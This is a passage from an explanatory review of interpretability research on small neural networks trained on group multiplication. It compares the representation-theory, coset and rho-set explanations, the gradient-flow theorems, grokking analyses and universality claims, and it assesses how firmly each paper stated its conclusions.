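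The second part of the result is that every irrep appears. This is because, in these networks, the correct answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's score by the same amount. The score is therefore a constant plus a spike at z = xy, and a spike has a component in every irrep.

The ReLU networks trained on S5 don't match this second part. The main 2023 network used two of the six irreps. It had 128 neurons, far fewer than the 1,190 the theorem requires, and its weight decay penalised a different norm. For groups that fail the third condition, each neuron in a maximum-margin network still uses one irrep, but only some of the irreps appear.

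Morwani and colleagues also trained squaring networks on S5 with a penalty on the L₂,₃ norm. The margin approached the predicted value, nearly all of each neuron's weight ended up in one irrep, and the larger irreps had more neurons. The pattern was less exact in networks with a ReLU and ordinary weight decay. When these were trained on addition modulo 71, a neuron's strongest frequency held about 90% of the power of its input weights, compared with almost 100% in squaring networks.

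The margin result describes the best solution but not how training reaches it. Gradient descent could stall at a worse solution, and ruling this out requires tracking how the weights change during training.

### A theorem about gradient flow

He et al. followed how squaring neurons change during training. They describe each neuron by a positive scale factor and three functions of unit length, w_l, w_r and w_u. They train on the complete multiplication table with cross-entropy loss. In the first stage, the scale factors stay fixed at a small value. The functions start in random directions and follow gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. In the second stage, the functions stay fixed and only the scale factors change.

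When the scale factors are small, all logits are close to zero and the loss is approximately linear in them. Minimising this loss means raising the correct answer's logit relative to the average logit. Because a linear loss is a sum of contributions from individual neurons, each neuron evolves independently.

In each irrep, the three functions have coefficient matrices L, R and U, with w_l(x) = tr(ρ(x)L) and likewise for the other two. He and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the random start, every neuron approaches a state with these properties:

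1. The three functions lie in one nontrivial irrep and its complex conjugate. (A real irrep is its own conjugate.)
2. L, R and U all have rank one.
3. Each matrix is a positive multiple of a product of the other two: U ∝ RL, L ∝ R\*U and R ∝ UL\*, where the star means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates.

In a commutative group the matrices are single numbers, and the third property only requires the phase of U to be the sum of the phases of L and R. For larger matrices, the three relations are separate requirements.

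For squaring neurons, the theorem thus derives the form that Wu and colleagues had found by regression in ReLU networks. The matrices of their ρ-set neuron, L = abᵀ, R = −b′aᵀ and U = −b′bᵀ, satisfy all three relations.

The theorem describes the flow under the linear approximation to the loss. He and colleagues prove that the real weights stay close to the approximate ones for any fixed length of time if the scale factors are small enough. But their bound on the gap grows exponentially with time, so it doesn't establish where the real weights settle.

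### Why one irrep and one direction win

Under this approximation, each neuron climbs an energy,

Ω = Σ d · tr(U\*RL),

where the sum runs over the nontrivial irreps. This is the average of w_l(x)w_r(y)w_u(xy) over the multiplication table, after removing the constant part of each function. It is large when the product of the two input values is a good guide to the outgoing weight of the correct answer. The same product of three quantities appeared in the margin argument.

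With a suitable unit of time, the left weights change as

dL/dt = R\*U − |G|Ω · L,

and R and U follow similar equations. The first term makes L grow towards the product of the other two matrices. The second keeps the function's length at 1 by shrinking all its components at the same relative rate.

The simplest case is a neuron whose three matrices are already aligned and have the same singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions). Each singular value σ then obeys

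dσ/dt = σ² − |G|Ω · σ.

For any two singular values σ₁ and σ₂, the logarithm of the ratio σ₁/σ₂ grows at the rate σ₁ − σ₂. The larger value therefore grows relative to the smaller one, and does so faster as the difference between them increases. This holds whether the two values belong to different irreps or to the same matrix, so the neuron ends up with a single irrep and a matrix of rank one.

The equations also explain why trained neurons have no constant part, which the coset account could not explain. The trivial irrep has no growth term, so once the energy is positive, a constant part can only shrink.

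To prove the theorem for arbitrary random starts, He and colleagues treat the three unit-length functions as a point on a curved surface, the product of three spheres. The flow moves this point uphill until it reaches an equilibrium, where the slope is zero. Besides the states described in the theorem, the flow has two kinds of unwanted equilibrium.

Some of them have negative energy, or have zero energy and no component in any nontrivial irrep. A neuron can reach these only if its three functions start with exactly equal amounts of every irrep. If the energy is negative, any initial difference between these amounts would keep growing exponentially, which is impossible because the functions have fixed length. A random start has such a difference with probability one.

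The other equilibria have either zero energy with a nontrivial irrep still present, or positive energy with more than one singular value left. At each of them, the energy curves upwards in some direction. For example, two equal singular values stay equal, but any slight difference between them grows. The set of starting points from which the flow converges to such an equilibrium has zero volume, so a random start almost surely avoids it too.

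### Stronger results for commutative groups

The theorem doesn't determine which irrep a neuron ends up with. He and colleagues answer this for commutative groups in the special case where the phases are already aligned and each irrep starts with the same amplitude in the input weights as in the output weights. The irrep with the largest initial amplitude then comes to dominate, and its lead grows exponentially. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initialization determines which irrep dominates. They prove separately that the phases align exponentially fast in a neuron that already has only one irrep. Neither result covers an ordinary initialization, where both processes happen together.

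They also work out what a very wide network contains after the first stage. For this they use the same input weights for x and y, and assume that no irrep other than the trivial one is its own conjugate, which for a commutative group means that its size is odd. Every pair of conjugate irreps then gets an equal share of the neurons, and the phases are spread evenly around the circle. Adding up all the neurons gives candidate z a score proportional to

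2[z = xy] + [z = x²] + [z = y²],

plus a constant, where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. The correct answer always wins, but the squares of the two inputs also receive some support. These extra peaks come from sharing the input weights. With independent phases for x and y, they average out. The restriction to odd size matters here, because in a group of even size two different inputs can have the same square, and the two extra peaks would then add up to 2 and tie with the correct answer.

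The second stage is straightforward once the correct answer has the highest score on every input. He and colleagues assume that all neurons share one scale factor, and prove that this factor grows at least logarithmically and that the loss falls below any chosen ε after a time of order |G|/ε. Their proof that the first stage reaches the necessary accuracy covers only commutative groups of odd size, and they rely on experiments for other groups.

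### The experiments

In the commutative example, a network with 1,024 neurons was trained on a group of 15 elements, which are pairs of numbers added modulo 3 in the first coordinate and modulo 5 in the second. Each neuron kept one frequency and its conjugate, and the phases of its two inputs summed to its output phase. The frequencies and phases were spread evenly across the neurons.

The non-commutative experiment used a group of 21 elements, generated by x and y with x⁷ = y³ = e and yxy⁻¹ = x². This group has three irreps of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3, which are conjugates of each other, so it covers both matrix-valued and complex irreps. In each of the 20 neurons shown, the weights ended up in a single conjugate pair of irreps. The ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest fell towards zero, and the matrices became proportional to the predicted products. Accuracy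 reached 100%, and the loss dropped once the scale factors could grow.

Two further experiments, one on S4, examined which irreps the neurons learn. Larger irreps got a larger share of the neurons, even though the highest energy available in a real irrep is proportional to 1/√d, which would seem to favor small irreps. He and colleagues attribute this to the random initialization. The squared size of an initial coefficient matrix is proportional to d on average, which gives larger irreps a head start.

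### How the vectors spread across neurons

A rank-one neuron has three vectors, a, b and b′, and the theorem doesn't determine how they vary from neuron to neuron. He et al. list the distribution of these vectors for higher-dimensional irreps as an open problem. For real irreps, symmetry determines part of the distribution.

The energy stays the same if L is replaced by PLQᵀ, R by SRPᵀ and U by SUQᵀ, where P, Q and S are any rotations of the irrep's d-dimensional space, because the rotations cancel in tr(UᵀRL). The distribution of random starts also stays the same, because rotating a uniformly random direction leaves it uniformly random. The distribution of final states must therefore have the same symmetry. Since L = abᵀ becomes (Pa)(Qb)ᵀ, and R and U change correspondingly, the directions of a, b and b′ must be uniformly random and independent of one another among the neurons that end up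 with this irrep.

In this case, the scores of squaring neurons average to GCR's character score, so a wide enough network in the theorem's setting multiplies representation matrices. It also answers every input correctly if the irreps its neurons learn together distinguish all the group elements.

The ReLU networks that fit the ρ-set account have neurons of the same form, but these neurons share the same a and use only a few different vectors b and b′. The theorem therefore explains the structure Wu and colleagues found within each neuron, but not this pattern across neurons.

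### Training on part of the table

He and colleagues train on the complete table, so their theorem can't cover generalisation to unseen pairs, and they leave grokking as an open problem. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) analyses training on a sample of the table with squared-error loss.

In this account, the output layer first memorises the training pairs by fitting them with the hidden layer's random features. The gradient reaching the hidden layer becomes a useful signal only after this, and its strength then depends on the weight decay. In an experiment on addition modulo 71, networks trained on 2,016 of the 5,041 pairs grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

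Training then increases a separate energy for each neuron, which measures how strongly the neuron's activation depends on the product xy. For squaring neurons trained on the complete multiplication table, Tian proves that every local maximum of this energy lies in a single irrep or a conjugate pair, and that the energy at the maximum is proportional to 1/d for real irreps. This agrees with the analysis by He and colleagues, because Tian's energy is proportional to the square of the largest Ω that the neuron's input weights allow.

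The new result is that these maxima remain when some of the pairs are missing. A random sample of about d²|G| log |G| pairs is enough with high probability. For modular addition, where the complex irreps have dimension 1, the share of the table needed shrinks roughly as (log n)/n. The results of experiments with 2,048 neurons and moduli of different sizes closely followed this curve. The formula is less informative for S5, because d² is up to 36 in a group of 120 elements and the constant in front is unknown. We can't use it to determine whether the 5,760 pairs used in 2023 should have been enough.

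With less data, solutions that memorise can coexist with ones that generalise. Tian trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 127. With learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the neurons learned cosines, but at 0.005 they learned features that had much higher energy and did not generalise. So the cosines were still local maxima of the energy, but no longer the highest ones.

### How neurons come to cover different irreps

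If each neuron evolved independently, the network would learn enough irreps only by chance. Tian identifies two effects that coordinate the neurons later in training. Neurons with similar activations push each other apart, and once the hidden layer has learned some irreps, the gradient changes so that the energy has local maxima only at the missing ones.

Marchetti and colleagues describe a similar process for networks that multiply a sequence of k elements. Their neurons have a polynomial activation of degree k and start with weights close to zero. While a neuron is still small, its weights turn towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error, and this direction lies in one irrep. A group of neurons then grows rapidly and removes that irrep's part of the error. The neurons that are still small learn the other irreps in the same way, so the loss falls in steps, one irrep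 at a time. The derivation assumes that neurons stay in their irrep while they grow, which held approximately in experiments with small initial weights.

This theory also predicts the order in which the neurons learn the irreps. With one-hot inputs and real irreps, they first learn the irrep with the largest value of 1/d^((k−1)/2). For S3, this value is 1.4 times as large for the sign irrep as for the triangle irrep when k = 2, and four times as large when k = 5. In training runs on S3 with k from 2 to 5, the delay between learning the sign and the triangle did increase with k.

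For k = 2 the formula is 1/√d, which favors small irreps. The same preference did not predict the share of neurons that learned each irrep on S4. The two findings are compatible because the formula concerns the order in which irreps appear, while the shares measure how many neurons learn each one. The starting conditions also differ. Neurons that start near zero can grow at different speeds, whereas He and colleagues keep all neurons at a fixed length in the first stage.

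A network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with the sequence length k. Marchetti and colleagues show that a recurrent network could instead reuse the solution for pairs at every step, with a width that doesn't depend on k. A deep network could multiply neighbouring elements in parallel, using about log₂ k layers. The researchers construct these solutions by hand and don't prove that training finds them.

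On cyclic groups, ReLU networks learned the irreps in much the same order as networks with polynomial activations. With two inputs, tanh networks instead seemed to learn several irreps at once. Near zero, tanh has no quadratic term, the term that combines two inputs. The ReLU result is encouraging, but it is an observation about commutative groups, not a proof.

### Whether any of the theorems predicts cosets

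Marchetti and colleagues call their rank-one matrices essentially equivalent to the ρ-sets of Wu and colleagues. This is true only in a weak sense, because every vector belongs to some ρ-set, so any rank-one neuron qualifies. Cosets appear only if the vector b has few images under ρ.

None of these theorems predicts that a neuron's weights will be constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup. In the setting of He and colleagues, the final energy is the same whatever directions a, b and b′ have, so nothing favours a vector with few images. The symmetry argument implies the opposite for a uniformly random b in the standard irrep of S5. Such a b has 120 different images with probability one, so the neuron's weights aren't constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup.

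The cosets in trained networks must then come from something this theorem leaves out. Candidates include the ReLU, the small number of neurons, ordinary weight decay, the missing pairs and the interactions between neurons.

Multiplying all three functions of a squaring neuron by the sign of the permutation leaves the energy unchanged, because sign(x) · sign(y) · sign(xy) = 1. The theorem's neurons must therefore converge to the standard irrep and to its product with the sign equally often. But the ReLU networks of Chughtai and coworkers learned the first much more often than the second. Wu and colleagues explain this difference by the size of the smallest ρ-sets, since a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first irrep and 100 for the second. Across all the irreps of S5, the size of an irrep's smallest ρ-set, unlike its dimension, predicts how often networks learn it.

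This suggests that having a limited number of neurons matters. Uniformly random vectors cancel the unwanted terms only on average over many neurons, whereas 25 neurons built from five vectors can produce an exact solution. The ReLU may also contribute directly, because the symmetry argument depends on squaring. With a ReLU, some directions for a neuron's vectors could work better than others, but nobody has proved that the best directions are those with few images.

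## Whether separately trained networks learn the same solution

Chughtai and colleagues divided the universality hypothesis into a strong claim, that the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained networks, and a weak claim, that all the networks follow common principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. For group multiplication, they took irreps as the features, so the weak claim means that every network runs GCR, and the strong claim means that they all run it on the same irreps. They concluded that their results supported the weak claim and contradicted the strong one.

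### Seven groups and two architectures

The 2023 appendix lists the irreps each network used in its logits, in the order it learned them. The table below counts them for the four networks of each kind. "Simple" means the network with one hidden layer and no attention.

| Group | Nontrivial real irreps available | Used by simple networks | Used by transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition modulo 113 (C113) | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 |
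| addition modulo 118 (C118) | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 |
| symmetries of a 59-sided polygon (D59) | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| symmetries of a 61-sided polygon (D61) | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| S5 | 6 | 2–4 | 2 |
| S6 | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| A5 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

Transformers consistently used fewer irreps, although they have more parameters. (The one with nine had a test loss of 0.065, thousands of times higher than the other three for that group.)

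In every group, the irreps that a network used accounted for nearly all of its embeddings, averaging at least 99% of the input weights and 93% of the unembedding in the simple networks. This is strong evidence in S5, where the sign and standard irreps supply only 17 of the 120 independent functions on the group. The evidence is much weaker in A5, because one network there used all four nontrivial irreps. These supply 59 of the 60 functions, so almost any weights would have scored as high.

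The networks differed in which irreps they learned and in what order. No frequency appeared in all four simple networks trained modulo 113, and only one appeared in more than one of the four transformers. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simpler irreps first, using dimension as a rough measure of complexity. Networks trained on S5 consistently learned the one-dimensional sign irrep first. But all four simple networks trained on A5 learned some irrep before one of lower dimension, and one network trained on a dihedral group learned the sign irrep eighth.

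These differences can appear in the training curves. In one S5 run, the test loss fell when the network had learned the standard irrep, levelled off while it learned a five-dimensional irrep at around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

The 50 extra runs on S5 give a better idea of how often networks learn each irrep. The sign and standard irreps were the most common, and a network typically learned just those two. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at roughly equal rates. No network learned the six-dimensional irrep.

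### Overtones in the lists

The counts for the simple networks probably overstate how many irreps each network selected independently. One network trained modulo 118 has twelve listed frequencies. The first six are 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, and the last six (2, 20, 24, 28, 44 and 56) are their doubles. Because k and 118 − k are the same frequency, doubling 31 gives 62, which is the same as 56.

The ReLU can explain this. It distorts a cosine, adding overtones at multiples of the original frequency, and the unembedding can use the one at twice that frequency. The simple networks trained modulo 113 show the same pattern less completely. Of the 49 entries in their lists, 27 have their double in the same list, compared with about 10 expected by chance. None of the lists for the eight transformers trained on the two cyclic groups contains both a frequency and its double.

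Chughtai and colleagues also set a very low threshold, counting an irrep as used if its logit similarity exceeded 0.005, which corresponds to 0.0025% of the logits' variance. Part of the difference between the two architectures may therefore come from counting irreps that contribute very little to the simple networks' logits.

### Differences that come from relabelling

Some of the differences between trained networks follow from the symmetry of the task. If we relabel each number x modulo 113 as 5x, the addition table stays correct, because 5x + 5y = 5(x + y), but a cosine of frequency k in the new labels is a cosine of frequency 5k in the old ones. One-hot inputs, random initial weights and randomly chosen training pairs don't favour either labelling, so a network must be equally likely to learn frequency k and frequency 5k.

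Because 113 is prime, any nonzero frequency can be turned into any other by multiplying it by a suitable number modulo 113. All 56 frequencies are therefore equally likely to be used, so every network could agree only if each used all of them. He et al. use a related symmetry in a proof about single neurons. Permuting the nontrivial irreps, while keeping conjugate pairs together, doesn't change the distribution of the starting weights, so no pair has an advantage.

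Similar relabellings exchange two-dimensional irreps with one another within D59 and within D61, and swap the two three-dimensional irreps of A5. In S6, an exceptional relabelling swaps the standard irrep with another five-dimensional one. We learn little about training from finding that networks choose differently among these irreps.

S5 is a better test because any relabelling that preserves its multiplication table just renames the five objects it permutes, which leaves every character unchanged. If networks learn one irrep of S5 more often than another, that reflects a real difference between the irreps.

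The simple networks trained on S5 are also more alike than the 2023 conclusion suggests. All 128 that Stander and colleagues trained had sign neurons and neurons for the subgroups that fix one object. If a neuron for one of these subgroups uses only one nontrivial irrep, it must be the standard irrep. Every network therefore seems to have had some sign neurons and some standard neurons, although a few neurons of either kind do not necessarily form a working circuit. The four transformers varied more. Two used the standard irrep, and two used its product with the sign irrep.

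### Why the standard irrep is more common

The standard irrep and its product with the sign irrep both have dimension 4, so dimension can't explain why the simple networks learned the standard irrep much more often. Chughtai and colleagues found this puzzling because the product performs better for the same total size of weights.

With GCR's scores, the second irrep gives the correct answer a lead of 3, compared with 2 for the standard irrep. However, a sign circuit can raise the standard irrep's lead to 3, and it doesn't increase the second irrep's lead. Since S5 networks learn the sign irrep early anyway, they gain less from the second irrep than the original leads suggest. This makes their preference for the standard irrep less surprising but doesn't explain it.

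Wu and colleagues explain it by the size of the smallest ρ-sets. In the standard irrep, swapping objects 2 and 3 leaves the vector b₁ unchanged. When the irrep is multiplied by the sign, the same swap sends b₁ to −b₁. The smallest ρ-set therefore has ten vectors instead of five, and a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for every pair | Frequency in the 50 runs |
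|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 2 | 4 | among the two most common |
| standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | among the two most common |
| five-dimensional, (2,2,1) | 5 | 6 | 36 | less common |
| standard × sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | less common |
| five-dimensional, (3,2) | 5 | 10 | 100 | less common |
| six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | never |

Wu and colleagues point out a match between set size and frequency, which is clearest at the two ends of the table. In the middle, the (2,2,1) irrep needs about a third as many neurons as the two irreps below it, but the 2023 runs learned all three about equally often.

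It's also unclear whether the number of neurons explains which irreps a network learns. In the 2023 experiments, widths from 32 to 256 neurons made no noticeable difference to which irreps the successful networks learned. A network with 32 neurons has room for complete sign and standard circuits but not for any of the larger ones, whereas one with 256 could hold two circuits of 100 neurons each. If space were the reason, the wider networks should have learned the larger circuits more often.

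Two other observations do suggest that the space available in a network affects which irreps it learns. Some small networks dropped the sign irrep late in training, which made room for one of higher dimension. The transformers had 512 neurons, and two of them learned the product of the standard and sign irreps.

The ρ-set size explanation does poorly on A5. The smallest ρ-sets have five vectors for the standard irrep, six for the five-dimensional irrep and 12 for each three-dimensional one, so the three-dimensional irreps should be the rarest if set size determined the frequencies. But among the eight A5 networks of 2023, seven used one three-dimensional irrep and six used the other, while five used the standard irrep and three used the five-dimensional one. This order matches dimension, with lower-dimensional irreps used more often.

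Eight networks are too few to settle the question, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Most of the A5 networks that Wu and colleagues trained lacked a complete circuit, often because many of the pairs were missing. The resources that a complete circuit requires may matter little if a network never forms one.

### What is left of weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues argued for weak universality by repeating the tests from their main network on all the others. These tests can't show that every network runs GCR, because a ρ-set circuit would pass them too.

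Separately trained networks do seem to learn the same kind of neuron, which is a weaker claim than learning the same solution. In all 100 S5 networks of Wu and colleagues, individual neurons used a single irrep and were constant on cosets. The whole circuits were less consistent, and only 55 of the networks fitted the ρ-set account. All 100 networks had the same training pairs, so this difference can't come from the data and probably comes from the random starting weights.

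Because of the coset pattern, separately trained networks share more structure within each neuron than the 2023 paper reported, but less in how the neurons work together.

The revised account also changes when two networks count as having the same solution. Two of the simple S5 networks of 2023 have the same features by the original criterion because both use exactly the sign and standard irreps. But as calculated earlier, one probably uses several different vectors a and the other probably uses a single one, a difference that a list of irreps doesn't capture.

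Other pairs of networks may have learned the same circuit up to a renaming of the objects. In the two S5 transformers that learned the sign and standard irreps, characters explain 59.06% and 59.07% of the logits' variance, and the test losses are 9.39 × 10⁻⁸ and 9.51 × 10⁻⁸. Two of the S6 transformers and two of the A5 transformers match almost as closely. A shared circuit is the simplest explanation, and comparing the weights directly would test it. If it is correct, strong universality holds for these pairs once we ignore the labels.

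Chughtai and colleagues concluded that researchers should check an explanation on many networks. Their main S5 network had revealed only two of the six possible circuits, and they hoped that checking more networks could produce a "periodic table" of the features available for a task. That advice is sound, but it would not have uncovered the problem with GCR, because the tests could not detect how the neurons shared their vectors.

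### Claims that the networks share one algorithm

Later papers make stronger claims of universality. The broadest is in the abstract of a Fields Institute talk, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*. According to the abstract, circuit descriptions that seem to conflict all implement the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and hidden features form geometrically equivalent shapes, or projections of them, across hundreds of separately trained networks.

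These claims don't contradict the variation found in 2023, because they describe the networks in less detail. Two networks that add modulo 113 with entirely different frequencies both use the approximate theorem and produce the same kind of torus or disc for each frequency.

Whether networks that form a torus and networks that form a disc share a solution depends on the level of description. The disc is a projection of the torus, so they share one if a projection counts as the same solution. But with a disc, a frequency contributes little for some input pairs, so a researcher who wants to predict which inputs give the correct answer the smallest lead should treat the two as different solutions.

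Marchetti and colleagues claim that their theory establishes a form of strong universality, in which networks learn irreps in order of increasing dimension. They argue that this order was hard to detect in the 2023 experiments because the effect is subtle with only two inputs.

Their claim concerns the order in which networks learn irreps. The networks minimise squared error, and a perfect solution contains every irrep, so the final set is not in doubt. For S5, their construction reaches a perfect solution with 7,140 neurons, while Chughtai and coworkers used 128. With one-hot inputs, the rule gives equal priority to real irreps of equal dimension, so it can't explain the preference for the standard irrep over its product with the sign irrep. The A5 networks of 2023 did not follow the order, but they used ReLUs and a different loss, which the theorem doesn't cover.

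### From a yes-or-no question to a distribution

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that it matters which solution a network learns because two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike any they have seen, depending on their algorithms. Group multiplication can't fully show this effect, because once a network gets the whole multiplication table right, no unfamiliar inputs remain. The network's solution still affects its confidence and how well it tolerates noise.

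Levine also poses an open problem that is more precise than either form of universality. The problem is to find the probability that a trained network uses each possible set of irreps, given the group, the width of the hidden layer, the strength of the weight decay and random Gaussian initial weights. Strong universality is the special case in which one set has probability 1. Levine proposes the 2023 tables as data that an answer must explain.

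For some groups, relabelling the elements gives part of the answer. It implies that, modulo 113, any two sets of frequencies that differ only by a common multiplier must be equally likely. Relabelling imposes no such constraint in S5, so a proof of the preference for the sign and standard irreps would have to be based on the training process.

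## How confidently each explanation was asserted

Both teams described their understanding of the networks as complete, but Stander and colleagues considered the two explanations drastically different. The teams agree on most of the measurements, and the networks are small enough to test on every possible input. Stander and colleagues replicated the 2023 results exactly, with help from the published code and personal communication.

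### The wording of the claims

Chughtai and colleagues start their abstract cautiously, with an algorithm that networks "may implement", but later say they can "completely characterize" the family of circuits and features that networks learn on this task.

Their appendix is more cautious about the central step. They call matrix multiplication hard to interpret in general, and write that they expect larger matrices to work much as the sign irrep does. For the standard irrep, then, they expected the hidden layer's main operation but had not found it. The abstract does not mention this.

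The appendix also repeats the claim to "completely understand the important algorithms" in the network, although characters leave much of the logits' variance unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues attributed this to the ReLUs multiplying imperfectly, but they had not shown that the ReLUs multiply at all.

In another test, they kept only the ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer in each of the 56 surveyed networks and measured the loss again. They summarised the results as showing no effect on performance, but their tables show that the loss rose in 20 of the networks, and more than tenfold in 19 of those.

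In 18 of the 20 networks, the loss stayed below 0.04. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so these networks got at least 94% of the pairs right. In the other two, the loss rose much higher, from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.01 in a transformer trained on addition modulo 118 and from 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.38 in one trained on the symmetries of a 61-sided polygon. Fourteen of the 20 networks were trained on cyclic groups, which are also the groups where characters explain the logits best. GCR therefore did well on one test and worse on the other for the same networks.

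Stander and colleagues say in their list of contributions that they "completely reverse engineer" a network trained on S5 and S6. Elsewhere in their introduction, they claim only to have reverse engineered the most common mechanism, and say that cosets describe the vast majority of the circuits.

They also tried to work out where Chughtai and colleagues had gone wrong in 2023. They drew five steps from twelve interpretability papers: choose reference data, find the relevant neurons, show that these neurons account for much of the performance, propose a model of what they do, and test that model causally. In their view, Chughtai and colleagues reached the fourth step but were limited in the fifth because they had no precise mechanism for matrix multiplication to test.

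That seems a fair diagnosis, but their own causal tests were less decisive than they thought, since networks trained on addition modulo 53 respond to them in much the same way. In one ablation, they kept only the neurons with more than 90% of their weights in a single irrep, and accuracy on S5 was still 98.2% over 107 runs. When they removed those neurons, it fell to 8%. They took this as evidence that coset circuits are necessary and sufficient, but they had selected the neurons by irrep, so the result supports GCR just as well.

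Wu and colleagues worded their claims more carefully as they revised the paper. They changed the start of the title from "Unifying and Verifying" to "Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding". In the revised abstract, they describe the work as a step towards unifying the earlier explanations, and in the discussion they claim to understand only about half of the networks. Even so, in the section that introduces the ρ-set circuit, they say without qualification that trained models implement it.

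The average accuracy that Wu and colleagues guarantee also depends on which networks they include. One version of their paper classifies 38 of the 100 S5 networks as not fitting the account, while the published version classifies 45. The remaining networks have an average guaranteed accuracy of 82.3% in the first version and 91.7% in the published one, but the average over all 100 is almost the same, at 51.0% and 50.4%. Wu and colleagues found many of the exceptions by inspecting networks with poor bounds, so excluding them was likely to raise the average. The figure in their abstract avoids this problem because it is the share of all 100 networks with a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%.

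### Clues in the 2023 appendix

The 2023 project began with a conversation in which Joe Benton and Sam Marks connected S5 with representation theory, and Marks contributed the core idea of the GCR algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues then looked for the matrices that GCR would need and found them, but they also recorded two patterns that it does not predict.

The first was the clustering of the embeddings by cosets of a 12-element subgroup. Power and coworkers, who first reported grokking, had already seen clusters related to subgroups in the unembedding of S5 networks in 2022. Chughtai and colleagues tried to replicate that plot with the same method, t-SNE, but did not find the clusters in the unembedding. When they used principal component analysis, which projects the points onto the directions in which they vary most, the unembedding split into even and odd permutations.

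S5 has two kinds of 12-element subgroup, and Chughtai and colleagues do not say which they found. One kind consists of the even permutations that fix a particular object. Two permutations are in the same left coset of such a subgroup exactly when they have the same parity and send that object to the same place. If this was the kind they found, the clusters combined parity and the position of a single object, the two features for which Stander and colleagues later found neurons in every S5 network.

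Chughtai and colleagues had reasons to distrust a t-SNE plot, but they could have checked the pattern by calculating how much the weights vary within each coset, as Stander and colleagues later did for individual neurons. The plot also showed whole embeddings, which combine the weights of many neurons, so even a reliable plot would not have shown what each neuron does.

Stander and colleagues also took time to find the cosets. They had already seen that each neuron used a single irrep, but couldn't work out the mechanism from this. After many dead ends, they noticed one neuron whose activations were nearly constant on the cosets of F20, the 20-element subgroup. They found this so strange that they investigated further and found the coset circuit.

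The other pattern appears in a figure caption. Chughtai and colleagues had mapped the neurons' activity onto the 16 entries of the standard matrix ρ(xy), and they noted that some neurons correspond to a single row. A table of coefficients that is zero outside one row has rank one, and Wu and colleagues later used this property to extract the vectors a, b and b′. The caption mentions only some neurons and doesn't connect them to cosets, so it was a much weaker clue than it seems in hindsight.

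### How the explanations fell short

Evidence can fit rival explanations equally well. For example, logits that resemble characters are consistent with both matrix multiplication and coset counting. A true description can also leave out a step. GCR correctly places ρ(xy) in the hidden layer but doesn't show how the neurons produce it. A description can also be true of only some networks. For example, the ρ-set circuit accurately describes 55 out of 100.

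Repeating a measurement on more networks helps only with the last of these problems. In *Replicating Toy Models of Universality*, Reed (2024) repeated the 2023 tests of the logits and embeddings on networks trained on addition modulo 113, and judged this sufficient to confirm the 2023 paper's overall thesis. The replication supports the measurements. But this group has no useful subgroups, and the ρ-set account also predicts logits that are sums of characters here, so the tests could not show whether GCR was the right explanation.

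Chughtai and colleagues presented four kinds of evidence, from the logits, weights, activations and ablations. All four test for the same quantities, such as ρ(xy) and its character, so their agreement adds little evidence about how the network calculates those quantities.

The LessWrong post *How a network learns a finite group* made a riskier prediction. Its author compared two groups of 104 elements with the same character table, one with only real irreps and the other with quaternionic ones as well. The author measured how much more of the logits' variance the full matrices explain than the characters alone do, and expected a smaller difference for the group with only real irreps, whose matrices contain fewer independent numbers.

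It was larger instead, at 6.3 percentage points compared with 3.8, across 105 matched pairs of runs. The author says this is unexplained and does not claim to have settled the dispute. The author is less cautious about the coset explanation and calls the case against it "clean", even though the probes left out the non-normal subgroups.

### The original authors since 2023

In the coset paper, Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project. Chughtai later co-wrote *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which Wu and colleagues cite as evidence that many common interpretations of models are imprecise or incomplete.

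Chughtai and Nanda also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the coset paper. Members of the two teams could therefore work together, but they may still disagree about GCR.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse engineer networks and towards work that it can check on measurable proxy tasks. This change in research strategy has no direct bearing on whether the 2023 networks multiply matrices.

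### Whether an explanation has to be unique

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one compatible with the available evidence. Perfect accuracy on all 14,400 pairs of S5 doesn't make the mechanism identifiable, because very different networks can achieve it. For example, a network could memorise the table with one neuron per pair. Each neuron would receive 1 from its own x and 0 from any other x, and 0 from its own y and −1 from any other y, so it would fire only for its own pair and could raise the logit of the stored answer. The 25-neuron ρ-set circuit also gets every pair right, but without storing answers.

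Examining the weights is enough to tell these two networks apart. But a network can have more than one correct description even when we know all its weights. For example, the network with 125 ReLU neurons that multiplies permutation matrices is also a perfect coset circuit.

In that network, five neurons calculate each entry of the product matrix, and their total activation is 1 minus the entry. The entry in row 1 and column 5 is 1 if xy sends 5 to 1, and 0 otherwise. Its five neurons are therefore all inactive when xy is in the coset of permutations that send 5 to 1, and have a total activation of 1 when it isn't, so they detect the coset perfectly. Their input values are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues require. Researchers can therefore correctly describe this network as detecting cosets or as multiplying matrices.

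This supports the view that having several correct descriptions is not a problem. The irrep description explains why the logits contain certain characters, and the coset description explains why a neuron takes only a few values. For the weights on one side of a single neuron, the two together amount to the ρ-set description, at least for the smallest ρ-sets of S5.

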